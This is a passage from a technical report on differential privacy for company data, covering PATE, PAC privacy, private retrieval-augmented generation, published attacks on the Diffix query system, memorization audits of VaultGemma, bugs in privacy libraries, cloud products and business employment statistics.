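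Only 16 models voted in this test, which explains much of the poor result at ε = 1. By the printed formula, if ten predictions share the budget, the program picks a label only 36% of the time even when all 16 models agree on it. More models would make the vote more reliable, but each would have fewer photographs to learn from, and with 16 models each had only about 3,100.

Van der Maaten and Hannun acknowledge that their privacy accounting for predictions was fairly naive, because it counted the same privacy loss for every vote. They also ignored the privacy loss from choosing each method's settings on the private data. Their conclusion that private training is often better is sound for the methods they tested, but they didn't test the form of voting that loses the least privacy.

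### Using votes to train a second model

That form is PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, which Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. PATE counts a smaller privacy loss for a vote when the models agree. If 245 of 250 models predict the same label, changing one record is very unlikely to change the outcome, so the answer reveals little about any record.

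PATE also limits the number of votes by having the voting models, called teachers, label a fixed number of public examples. A new model, called the student, learns from these labels and from additional unlabeled public examples. The student never uses the private records directly, so the owner can publish it or let customers query it without limit.

For handwritten digits, the student needed about 100 noisy labels. Assuming the same privacy loss for every vote would give ε = 5.8, but PATE's accounting gives 2.04 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The student was 98% accurate, while DP-SGD at the time reached 97% at ε = 8. On photographs of house numbers, about 1,000 labels produced a student with 90.66% accuracy at ε = 8.19. The simpler accounting would give an ε of about 26.

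PATE's ε depends on how the teachers voted, so publishing it reveals something about the records, as with the ledger that chose ε from the exact answer. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) solves this by adding noise to the published ε, which raises it by less than half. Its version of PATE also withholds a label when the teachers disagree. Those labels add the most to ε and are the most likely to be wrong, so leaving them out improves both privacy and accuracy. This version worked at an ε below 1 on a task with 150 classes of characters.

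To use PATE, the manufacturer would need unlabelled readings that it didn't mind revealing, perhaps from a test machine, for the teacher models to label.

### Setting the noise by how much models disagree

Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, proposed a different guarantee, named after the term "probably approximately correct". The noise depends on how much the output varies across a chosen range of training sets, not on the most it could vary for any data. Zhu and colleagues applied this to predictions in 2026:

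1. Form 128 overlapping subsets of the records, so that each record is in exactly 64 of them.
2. Train a model on each subset, and secretly pick one subset at random.
3. For each query, compare the predictions of all 128 models. Release the prediction from the secret subset's model, with more noise the more the 128 predictions differ.

For an output that is a single number, the rule is

noise variance = variance of the 128 outputs / (2b).

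Here b is the query's budget, measured as mutual information, which is how much the answer reveals on average about which subset is the secret one. The budgets add up over queries. An attacker learns from each answer, so the program tracks what the attacker could have worked out so far and uses that to set the noise for the next answer. With b = 2⁻³², a million queries use a total of 0.00023. An attacker who starts from even odds can then correctly tell whether a record was in the secret subset at most 51.08% of the time.

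| Dataset | All records, no noise | One subset, no noise | One subset, b = 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 87.39% | 87.17% | 85.84% |
| Bank marketing | 91.98% | 91.69% | 90.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.37% | 95.80% | 87.79% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 84.02% | 77.79% | 56.11% |
| Film reviews | 87.10% | 85.13% | 69.10% |
| News topics | 91.61% | 90.44% | 79.25% |

Zhu and colleagues were surprised that accuracy hardly changes between b = 2⁻¹⁶ and b = 2⁻³², but the noise formula explains why. If all 128 models agree, the variance is zero and the released label is exact. If even one model disagrees, the noise at b = 2⁻³² is thousands of times larger than the difference between the two labels, so the answer is effectively a coin toss between them and a smaller b can't make it less accurate.

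The method therefore guesses on hard questions, although it is exact on easy ones. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but the manufacturer's customers care most about machines that might or might not be close to failure, and models are likely to disagree about those. The bank result is also weaker than it looks, because about 89% of the clients in that dataset turned the bank down, so a program that always predicted "no" would score nearly as well.

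For comparison, Zhu and colleagues tested differentially private voting with Gaussian noise. They set both methods so that the attacker could be right at most 73.1% of the time, the limit for ε = 1. As the number of queries grew, voting's accuracy fell to that of random guessing on all six datasets, even though they used the best number of models for it and ignored the privacy loss from choosing that number. But they counted the same privacy loss for every vote, so this baseline lacked PATE's main advantage.

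They also compare their 87.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 72.32% for the best network trained from scratch with differential privacy at ε = 1. A network first trained on public images does better than either, with 94.7% at ε = 1.

The noisy predictions can also train a student model. Zhu and colleagues had their system label 210,000 public images, and only 59% of the labels were right. The noise distribution is public, so a program can check whether a different label could plausibly have produced the same noisy output, and discard doubtful labels. The program kept 40% of the images, and over 95% of their labels were right. A student trained on these images reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the system that labelled them. The attacker's limit was 50.49%.

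### What PAC privacy gives up

Zhu and colleagues describe the 51.08% limit as matching differential privacy with ε = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The two guarantees match only in how often an attacker who starts from even odds can guess correctly. Differential privacy holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, while PAC privacy holds on average over a known distribution of training sets, here the 128 subsets. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Residual-PAC Privacy*, note that the automatic methods for achieving PAC privacy don't make neighbouring datasets hard to tell apart in the worst case unless the designer adds constraints. Xiao and Devadas acknowledge that their approach doesn't apply when nobody can simulate how the data arise.

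For a company, the biggest gap is that the guarantee does not hide which records the company has. It hides only which half of them trained the model, because the proof assumes the attacker already knows all the records.

Suppose a rival wants to find out whether an unusual order is on the retailer's ledger, and repeatedly asks for a prediction about that order. If the order is there, the 64 models trained on it may predict one label and the other 64 another, so the released label changes at random between queries. If it isn't, all 128 models may agree, and the label never changes. A few repeats could reveal whether the order is on the ledger without breaking the 51.08% limit.

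PAC privacy also suits predicted labels much better than totals, because labels often stay the same when half the records change and totals don't. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) applies the same noise rule to database queries. If a customer has made 100 purchases of 1 to 100 items each, the totals of random halves of those purchases differ by several hundred items. Limiting the attacker to a 73.1% success rate for one query takes noise that averages about 20% of the half's total. Laplace noise with the same limit averages 2% of the full total.

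### Language models that look up private documents

A language model can use private records without being trained on them. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds the documents that best match a question and gives them to the model with the question. The manufacturer could let customers ask about its repair logs this way. Private training would not protect the logs, because they reach the model only when someone asks a question.

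Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, adapted voting to this problem. Their program divides the retrieved documents into groups, and the model uses each group to propose the next word. It uses privacy budget only for words that the model would not have produced without the documents. At an ε of about 10, the answers were better than those produced without documents, but that ε covers only a single answer.

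*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that has a model answer the same question 80 times, using a different document each time, and counts how often each word appears in the answers. If the most frequent words are far enough ahead of the rest, the program releases them as keywords, and the model writes the final answer from the question and the keywords. The experiment scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their words matched a reference answer. On 100 general-knowledge questions, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 21.67 without documents, 22.55 at ε = 2 per answer and 25.18 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, the documents brought little or no benefit.

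These budgets add up quickly. Zhang (2026), a co-author of two of the systems described here, calculates in the survey *From One Query to Many* that 100 answers, each with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁴, have a total ε of 1,000. Even the best general accounting method reduces this by less than 0.001, because the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries only when the ε per query is small.

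*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each document its own privacy budget and draws on it only when the document is relevant to a question. In the main tests, each document could be used for only one question. For 100 unrelated questions at a total ε of 10, this usually gave better answers than using no documents. Drawing on the whole collection's budget for every question required an ε above 1,000 to do as well.

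The savings depend on customers asking about different things. Zhang calculates that a document relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of still being available after about 70 questions, while one relevant to a quarter of questions is likely to be used up within three. Repair logs for a common pump fault would soon run out. Wu and colleagues suggest keeping earlier answers as documents for later questions, which uses no more of the privacy budget, much as EDH-IIoT's ledger reuses its noisy totals.

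### Private copies of the documents

The owner can create a synthetic collection once and answer every query from it with no further privacy loss. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that groups documents by shared keywords. A language model then rewrites each group as a new text, with a limit on how much any one document can influence each word. The paper compares this method with one by Nicolas Grislain that protects each answer separately. The table shows accuracy for a model with 8 billion parameters.

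| Test | Questions | No documents | Each answer protected at ε = 10 | Synthetic documents, total ε = 10 | Unprotected documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented diseases | 1,000 | 0% | 48.9% (total ε about 10,000) | 61.3% | 86.2% |
| Film recommendations | 500 | 43.6% | 56.8% (about 5,000) | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Quiz questions | 102 | 88.2% | 84.9% (about 1,000) | 91.2% | 95.1% |

The disease test is the most relevant to a company's private records because the model can't have learned the answers from public text, whereas it scored 88% on the quiz questions without any documents. When Mori and colleagues fixed the total ε at 20, protecting each answer separately failed completely by 20 questions, while the synthetic documents worked equally well for any number of questions.

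However, they used a δ of 10⁻³, which is too large for a collection of even 1,000 documents. Neither method could handle rare topics. With a smaller model, accuracy on diseases that appeared in at most 30 documents was 0% with protected answers and 0.7% with synthetic documents, compared with 75% and 79% for diseases that appeared in more than 150. Mori and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since a reliable answer about a rare disease would reveal that someone had it. Both methods would probably do just as badly on repair logs for a rare fault.

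All these guarantees apply to single documents, but a customer may have several repair logs. Zhang calculates that at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the rule for groups of records gives a δ above 1 for just two documents, which means no privacy guarantee.

Many business assistants show the documents behind an answer so that users can check it. If the system protects only its answers, showing a real repair log breaks the guarantee for any ε, because that log could not appear if it weren't in the collection. An assistant that works only from synthetic documents can show its sources freely, but users would be checking the answer against an invented log.

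## Attacks and audits

A successful attack proves that a system leaks, but a failed one proves little, because a more skilled attacker might succeed. Attacks are most informative about systems that have no proof of privacy, and about software that may not do what its proof assumes.

### Rebuilding bank loans through Diffix

Diffix is a query system that the company Aircloak sold as an alternative to differential privacy. It sits between an analyst and a database, adds noise to each count, and allows unlimited queries. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) explains that, to prevent an attacker from averaging out the noise, Diffix generates it from the wording of each condition in a query, such as "age = 37", so the same condition always gets the same noise. A second layer of noise, meant to stop differencing attacks, also depends on which people the query covers. Diffix also suppresses counts of only a few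 people.

Aircloak offered up to $5,000 for a successful attack. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) responded with a version of the reconstruction attack that Nissim had helped invent in 2003. They targeted a table of real loans from a Czech bank, where they knew the clients' numbers and wanted to find out which loans had a certain status.

The attack needs counts over random groups of clients. Diffix had no command for choosing a random group, and selecting one with a long list of conditions would have added too much noise. Cohen and Nissim instead multiplied each client number by a prime, raised the product to a power such as 0.7, and counted only clients for whom a chosen digit of the result met a simple test. This took one short condition, and the groups were random enough for the attack.

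The attack used 3,500 such queries for each of four groups of 73 to 142 loans. The noise in each answer had a standard deviation of 4, well below the square root of the number of loans, so theory predicted that the attack could work. It recovered the status of every loan correctly. In simulations with 100 loans, about 2,050 queries were enough for 99% accuracy, and the calculation took under four seconds on a laptop.

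A privacy budget would have stopped this attack almost immediately. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4, a single count already has an ε slightly above 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. If about a third of the 3,500 queries count a given loan, the total ε for that loan is about 80.

### Reading a secret from the noise

In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) attacked Diffix by exploiting the noise it adds to query answers. Suppose Bob is the only 37-year-old in his postcode, and an attacker wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many people in the postcode don't have HIV, then how many of those people are not 37.

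If Bob has HIV, neither query counts him. Both queries then cover the same people, so most of their noise is identical and cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If Bob doesn't have HIV, only one query counts him, so the noise that depends on the group differs between the answers. For an attacker who knows five facts about Bob, the difference between the answers has a variance of 2 if he has HIV and 12 if he doesn't.

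One pair of queries gives only weak evidence, and repeating it returns the same answers. But the attacker can get new noise by adding a condition that changes the wording without changing who is counted, such as "age is not 15" in a query about 37-year-olds. Across these wordings, the difference between the two answers stays nearly constant if Bob has HIV and varies if he doesn't.

With ten such extra conditions, Gadotti and colleagues correctly inferred a private attribute for 87% to 97% of the people they targeted in four datasets, using a median of 304 queries per person. A version that needed at most 32 queries per person could target 55% of people and inferred the attribute correctly for 92% of those.

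The attacker must already know that the person is in the data, along with several facts about them. For one census dataset, the attacker needed to know every column except the private one. Gadotti and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Diffix's counting method, whereas Cohen and Nissim used the real system. The attack worked just as well when Gadotti and colleagues filled the private column with random values, so it did not rely on guessing the private value from other columns.

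Diffix's designers responded to an earlier version of the attack by arguing that real datasets rarely meet its assumptions. That version needed outside confirmation that the facts the attacker knew matched only one person. In the version with reworded queries, the attacker can check the assumptions by querying Diffix.

### Why a ledger must charge for every new wording

Diffix based its noise on the wording of a query, but the information an answer reveals depends on the records it covers. Anyone who can word a query about the same records in many ways can get many different noisy answers, with no limit on the number unless there is a privacy budget.

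Detecting equivalent wordings is hard. "Age is not 15" makes no difference only if the database contains no matching 15-year-olds, so the program has to check the data. If it then ignores the condition, the smaller noise can reveal that there are none. Aircloak responded to the attacks by restricting the query language. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version that doesn't let analysts specify which people a count includes, which blocks the original reconstruction attack but gives analysts less flexibility.

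EDH-IIoT's ledger returns a stored answer when someone repeats a query and draws fresh noise for a new one. This is safe only if the ledger counts every new wording against the privacy budget. Suppose a rival finds many ways to ask for Bob's total purchases, each answered at ε = 0.1. With a budget of 1, the rival gets ten answers, and their average is off by about 350 items. A single answer at ε = 1 would be off by only 100, so rewording the query doesn't help the rival. If the ledger doesn't count new wordings, 1,000 of them reduce the error to about 36 items.

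### Two tests of what VaultGemma memorized

Attacks on trained models often look for memorized text. Google's researchers took about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. According to *VaultGemma*, they detected no memorization, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. The same test found some memorized text in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

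In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) studied text that models were more likely to memorize. They chose 14,460 sequences that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. They excluded trivial repetition and kept only sequences whose opening has a single continuation in the Pile. The table shows how often each model reproduced the 50 tokens after the opening.

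| Model | Exact, one try | Within 10%, one try | Exact, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not given |

When Diwan and colleagues required 75 matching tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still reproduced 4.3% of the sequences exactly, compared with 7.8% for Gemma 2 2B.

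Both test results can be correct. A random sample consists mostly of text that occurs once or a few times, and VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's sampling could include the same document in the training mixture up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. The same passage may also appear in many different documents.

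The privacy parameter ε = 2 for one sequence becomes 14 for seven copies under the rule for groups of records. Training on all seven could then make the model up to 1.2 million times as likely to produce the passage, plus a small allowance from δ. From 11 copies on, that allowance exceeds 1 and the rule gives no protection. VaultGemma can therefore reproduce frequent text without violating its guarantee. For the same reason, sequence-level privacy gives almost no protection to a confidential paragraph that a company's staff paste into hundreds of reports.

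In the later study, Diwan and colleagues couldn't inspect VaultGemma's training data, so they don't know how often, if at all, each sequence occurred there. Language models also sometimes complete text that wasn't in their training data, and the study had no comparison set of similar text known to be absent from it.

In one of their examples, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character fingerprint of a file, and produced the second half. The probability of guessing those 20 characters is about 10⁻²⁴, so the hash was almost certainly in the training data.

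The comparison between models doesn't isolate the effect of differential privacy either. Gemma 2 2B is larger than VaultGemma, and larger models memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is closer in size but was trained on different text. VaultGemma is also weaker overall, which may reduce how much training text it can reproduce.

Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 short prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers matched real people's details online. The researchers don't treat this as evidence of memorization, because they couldn't check whether the details were in the training data.

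### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

An auditor can avoid the problem of unknown training data by planting invented records, called canaries. The auditor trains on some canaries, keeps similar ones out, and uses membership inference to guess which were in. Differential privacy limits an attacker's error rates, so the measured rates give a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate).

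For example, suppose an auditor trains a small model 2,000 times, with a canary in half of the runs. The attack detects the canary in 300 of the 1,000 runs that used it and raises 10 false alarms in the other 1,000. Ignoring a tiny δ, the rates of 30% and 1% suggest an ε of at least ln 30, or about 3.4. At 95% confidence, the lower bound drops to 2.7.

Even an attack that made no mistakes in 2,000 runs would prove only that ε is at least 5.6. An audit of this size therefore can't distinguish a model with ε = 8 from one that exposes the canary completely.

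Training a large model thousands of times is impractical. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes how researchers instead began planting many independent canaries in a single training run, so that each canary provides some of the evidence.

### Measured loss is usually far below the promise

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers on audits. For simple mechanisms, such as Gaussian noise on one answer, even a single run can give a measured privacy loss close to the proven bound. For DP-SGD, the best single-run audit measured an ε of about 4.5, compared with a proven bound of 8. That audit assumed an unusually powerful attacker, who could see every intermediate model and insert gradients directly.

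Other audits measure much less privacy loss. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports lower bounds on ε of roughly 0.7 to 1 for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, and close to zero at ε = 1. Results varied widely from run to run.

When auditors test DP-SGD one step at a time, with access to the updates and control over the canary's gradient, their measurements closely match the theory, so the gap between the best attacks and the proofs doesn't mean that the proofs overstate the privacy loss. For attackers who see only the finished model, nobody has closed that gap except for simple models such as logistic regression.

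Some of the gap comes from converting ε into a risk too loosely, which Gomez and colleagues also criticize. In *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an article from the European health-data project SYNTHIA, two researchers at Lausanne University Hospital describe a case in which a more precise method lowers the maximum risk from 99% to 26%. They add that practical attacks often have limited success even at ε = 100.

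Choosing the noise on that basis would be risky, because the measured loss depends heavily on the canaries. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on emails from the energy company Enron, using DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of only 0.004. The proven μ was about 13,000, which is too large to guarantee any privacy. Assuming that each email took part in five steps lowers μ only to about 570.

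Mitchell and colleagues planted several kinds of canary once each, including real emails, random tokens and a template filled with invented personal details. For all of these, the attack stayed below their threshold for concern of detecting 75% of canaries with 25% false alarms. It crossed the threshold only for a new kind of canary, emails that a language model had written with its randomness turned up, so an audit using only the older kinds would have missed the leak. The new emails were unusual enough to stand out but similar enough to normal text for the audited model to learn.

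Repetition made canaries easier to detect. When Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model without differential privacy and planted each canary ten times, the attack identified the most detectable kinds perfectly.

To test whether releasing only text generated by that model would be safe, they also trained a second model on 100,000 generated emails and attacked it. The attack was weaker, but it could still detect canaries and recover parts of some. Synthetic records from a model trained without differential privacy can therefore leak information from the original records, even if the owner never releases the model.

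### Errors in privacy software

An audit that measures an ε of 4.5 on a correct program with ε = 8 could also pass a faulty program with an ε well above 8. Inspecting the program's internal steps can reveal smaller errors.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers. In the second run, the tool replaces every noisy output with the one from the first run. Everything the program computes from those outputs should then be identical in both runs, and the exact values that go into the noise step should differ by no more than the stated sensitivity. Any other difference points to an error.

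They tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. The table gives four examples.

| Software | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | It clips the data but then uses the unclipped copy | One extreme record can exceed the sensitivity by any amount |
| Diffprivlib | Its linear regression uses only a column's lower limit to set the sensitivity | Too little noise, possibly none |
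| Synthcity | Certain settings make the noise scale zero | The program releases exact values |
| MOSTLY AI | Two noisy steps each use ε, but the program counts only one | The true ε can be twice the reported one |

Many Python libraries also mishandled infinite values and the special value "not a number". Comparisons with "not a number" are usually false, so a clipping check can leave it unchanged.

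The tool found no violation in JAX Privacy, which supplied VaultGemma's clipping and noise code. This is reassuring but doesn't prove the code correct, because Cebere and colleagues tested only some datasets and parts of the code. They also stopped at the first error in each implementation, so the faulty implementations may contain more errors.

The tool flagged Opacus for using the private number of records in the divisor, the problem that Wang and colleagues analysed. Someone had reported a similar issue more than two years earlier, and it was still present. Many earlier audits of DP-SGD had found no violation, but according to Wang and colleagues, these mostly tested the noisy sum without the division that follows it in practice.

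A company could run the same kind of check on a ledger's chaincode before relying on it. In the simulated ledgers, adding one oversized order to the second dataset would expose the missing cap on purchases.

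## Query systems and business statistics in use

A company can add noise to query answers without writing its own software, because Snowflake, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud all offer differential privacy in products for sharing data. Government statistical agencies have a harder task, because their figures cover every employer in a region, including a few very large ones.

### Three commercial products

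The table compares Snowflake's database, Google's BigQuery database, and AWS Clean Rooms, a service in which companies analyse their combined data.

| | Snowflake | AWS Clean Rooms | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of privacy | One kind of entity, chosen by the owner | An individual user | Whatever a chosen ID column identifies |
| What sets the noise | The range of values declared for a column | A setting that hides 10 to 100 users per query | Stated bounds on each contribution |
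| Who shares a budget | Users grouped by name or role | Everyone querying the collaboration's protected tables | Subscribers to the shared data |
| When it renews | Weekly by default | Monthly or never | Queries stop at a total ε or δ |

Snowflake and BigQuery limit contributions, a step missing from the simulated ledgers. Snowflake adds enough noise to hide any value in a column's declared range, and the owner can exclude or clip values outside it. With Laplace noise, declaring a range of 0 to 10,000 items instead of 0 to 100 would make the noise 100 times larger. BigQuery clips values to stated bounds, as Google Cloud's *Differentially private aggregate functions* explains. BigQuery also combines each entity's rows and limits how many groups an entity can contribute to, so it can protect a whole customer rather than just one purchase.

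Google's example query uses ε = 10 and δ = 0.01. These settings are unsuitable for reuse, because that δ is far too large even for a table of 100 customers.

A supply-chain table usually names several kinds of company, but Snowflake can protect only one kind of entity per table. If a retailer chooses to protect its customers, its suppliers get no guarantee of their own. Snowflake's *Implementing differential privacy* lists this limitation. It also states that a data provider can't monitor the privacy loss from queries run in another account, which is a drawback for companies that share data so that others can query it.

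Snowflake's *Using privacy policies for differential privacy* describes budgets that depend on a user's name or role. Users with separate budgets can pool their answers. AWS avoids this problem within a collaboration because it applies one budget to all the protected tables.

### What a budget reset does to the guarantee

Snowflake justifies resetting its privacy budget weekly by pointing out that owners keep adding data, and analysts have not yet learned anything about the new records. But the reset also allows more queries about the old records. AWS warns that its monthly refresh can reveal "arbitrary amounts of information" about rows that analysts query repeatedly.

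Suppose a retailer allows ε = 1 per month, the lowest setting in AWS's *DifferentialPrivacyTemplateParametersInput*. The table shows the effect on a record that stays in the data while analysts use the full budget every month. The last two columns assume Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Time in the data | Total ε, simple addition | Total ε, exact Gaussian accounting | Most often right, from even odds |
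|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1 | 54.7% |
| 1 year | 12 | 3.9 | 65.9% |
| 5 years | 60 | 9.9 | 82.1% |

Exact accounting slows the growth but doesn't stop it. At AWS's highest setting, ε = 20, simple addition gives 240 after a year.

Resetting the privacy budget also makes the averaging attack possible again. Suppose purchases are capped at 100 items and a rival uses each month's ε of 1 to query the same customer's past total. Each answer is off by 100 items on average, but the mean of a year's answers is off by about 33, and the mean of five years' answers by about 15.

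An example in Snowflake's documentation sets a limit of 300 and allows up to 0.1 per answer, enough for 3,000 answers per reset. Even if each answer satisfies ε = 0.1 with δ = 0, the filter by Whitehouse and colleagues gives a total ε of about 44 for one week at δ = 10⁻⁶, and nearly 1,000 after a year of weekly resets. No useful guarantee remains at that level, though these are example settings, not Snowflake's defaults.

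Resetting the privacy budget each month is harmless if each month's queries cover only that month's records and the unit of privacy is one record. The retailer could put each month's sales in a separate table with a budget that never renews. If the unit is a customer who buys every month, the privacy losses still add up across months.

In October 2025, AWS (2025) added a different kind of limit, called a data access budget, which caps the number of times others can use a table to run queries or train models. The owner can set a lifetime cap, a daily, weekly or monthly cap, or both. The budget helps control access, but it doesn't measure privacy loss, because a query would count as one use whether it returned an exact total or a very noisy one.

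A buyer of any of these products therefore needs to know the value of ε, the unit of privacy, and the period that ε covers.

### One huge employer among many small ones

Official statistics provide better evidence about company data than product documentation does, because researchers have measured the errors. The main difficulty is skew, meaning that a few employers are far larger than the rest. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2026), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, compare an ice-cream shop with a handful of employees to the Disneyland Resort in California, which has about 36,000.

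To hide whether the resort is in the data at ε = 1, Laplace noise needs a scale of 36,000. If the same region has 1,000 shops with ten workers each, the average error is more than three times the shops' combined employment. Noise that hides only one worker has an average error of 1, so a total dominated by the resort would reveal the resort's size almost exactly.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) faces this problem in its Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which covers more than 10 million establishments (single places of business, such as one restaurant in a chain). It protects these figures by withholding many of them. Under one common rule, an agency withholds a total if the second-largest employer could subtract its own figure from it and estimate the largest employer's figure too closely. The agency then withholds further totals so that nobody can work out the first ones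 by subtraction.

The BLS withholds about 60% of some 3.6 million figures to protect businesses, but the protection is still fragile. The states own the data they collect and can publish their own statistics. Webb and colleagues warn that one state's release could help someone recover figures withheld to protect businesses in another state.

According to *Total Error and Variability Measures for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators* (2020), the US Census Bureau applies noise to these statistics by multiplying each establishment's data by a secret factor slightly above or below 1 before computing totals. The size of the distortion has a minimum and a maximum, and each establishment's factor stays the same every quarter. Keeping the factor fixed prevents anyone from averaging out the noise. But the factor also cancels when someone divides one quarter's figure by another's, so the growth rate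 of a total that covered only one establishment would be exact.

In 2017, Samuel Haney and colleagues developed one of the first alternatives with a formal guarantee. According to Webb and colleagues, it used random factors, among other methods, to protect each total to within a percentage of its value.

### Letting privacy loss grow with size

Seeman, Sexton and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, allow larger establishments to lose more privacy. Their definition replaces the constant ρ in zCDP with a policy function P. For any two datasets that differ only in the record r, the limit changes from ρλ to

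P(r) × λ.

The agency publishes the function but not its value for any real establishment, because that value would reveal the establishment's size. Each business can use the function to look up its own privacy loss.

The simplest way to meet this definition is to split large records. With a threshold of 10 employees, a plant with 10,000 employees is split into 1,000 pieces, and the noise only has to hide one piece. Under the zCDP rule for groups, the plant's privacy loss is 1,000², or one million, times the loss for one piece.

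Finley, Caruso and colleagues (2024), in *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy*, look for methods with slower growth. One method takes a function of the total, such as its fourth root or logarithm, adds Gaussian noise and converts the result back. The table uses their example of six establishments with a total of 10,070 employees. The last row, calculated from their formulas, gives the standard deviation of the published total.

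| Employees | Loss with splitting | Loss with fourth root | Loss with logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.56 | 1.16 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.68 | 1.47 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| Typical error in the total | 7 | 8,800 | 74,000 |

(The paper prints the loss of 10.6 as 1.6, which must be a misprint.) The example makes the newer methods look better than they are, because it compares privacy without comparing accuracy. At these settings, the error is 87% with the fourth root and more than 700% with the logarithm. Less noise would reduce the errors but increase every loss in those columns.

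Noise with heavier tails gives a clearer benefit. Finley and colleagues prove that if the noise has a density proportional to e^(f(|z|)), where f is decreasing and convex, a record that can change the total by Δ has

ε = f(0) − f(Δ).

Heavy-tailed noise with density proportional to (1 + |z|/100)⁻⁴ has an average error of 50 and gives an establishment with Δ employees an ε of 4 ln(1 + Δ/100). Laplace noise with the same average error gives ε = Δ/50. For an establishment with 10 employees, switching from Laplace to the heavy-tailed noise raises ε from 0.2 to 0.38. For one with 10,000, it lowers ε from 200 to about 18. That is a large improvement, but an ε of 18 still lets an attacker become almost certain that the establishment is in the data.

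### Tests on simulated and synthetic business data

Seeman and colleagues first tested splitting on simulated data with extreme outliers. At ρ = 1, the median error was 10%, and fewer than 1% of records had a privacy loss above 1. But ρ = 1 does not strongly protect the other 99%, since it corresponds to an ε of about 7.3 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

They also used an artificial version of the Census Bureau's County Business Patterns, which reports employment and payroll by county and industry. Ordinary zCDP needs a cap on each establishment, and they tried employment caps of 1,000, 300 and 100. None gave reasonable results, and most errors for employment and payroll were above 5%. Splitting gave far smaller errors, but the test covered only groups of at least 100 establishments, and smaller groups would be harder.

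The gain in accuracy weakens privacy protection for the largest employers. With the most cautious threshold, 100 employees, about 97% of establishments are not split when employment is the only measure used. A plant with 10,000 employees has 10,000 times the privacy loss of an unsplit one.

### Whether large firms should get less protection

Per-record privacy gives the weakest guarantee to the largest firms, which may have the most information to protect. Webb and colleagues argue that policymakers would find this hard to justify.

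Finley and colleagues reply that large firms often have to publish such figures anyway, so further disclosure does them less harm. Three of the eight authors work at the Census Bureau, but the paper states that it doesn't represent the Bureau's views. Their reply is reasonable for the total headcount of a listed company, but weaker for a large private firm or for the payroll of one plant, which a company may never publish. Title 13, the federal law the paper cites, protects the data of individual businesses without an exception for large ones.

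### Hiding the exact size instead of the presence

Webb and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by changing what the noise hides. Everyone knows that Disneyland exists, so there is no need to hide its presence in an employment census. They instead hide its exact size within a range. Two possible sizes x and y count as close if

|√x − √y| ≤ γ,

where the agency chooses γ. The published figures must then satisfy the μ limit of Gaussian differential privacy for any two close sizes.

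With the square root, larger employers get a wider protected range, but it is a smaller percentage of their size. The table compares this with a logarithm, which gives every employer a protected range of about the same percentage of its size.

| Employees | Range with square root, γ = 0.5 | Range with logarithm, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 to 5.0 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| 36 | 30.2 to 42.2 | 32.6 to 39.8 |
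| 360 | 341 to 379 | 326 to 398 |
| 36,000 | 35,811 to 36,190 | 32,574 to 39,786 |

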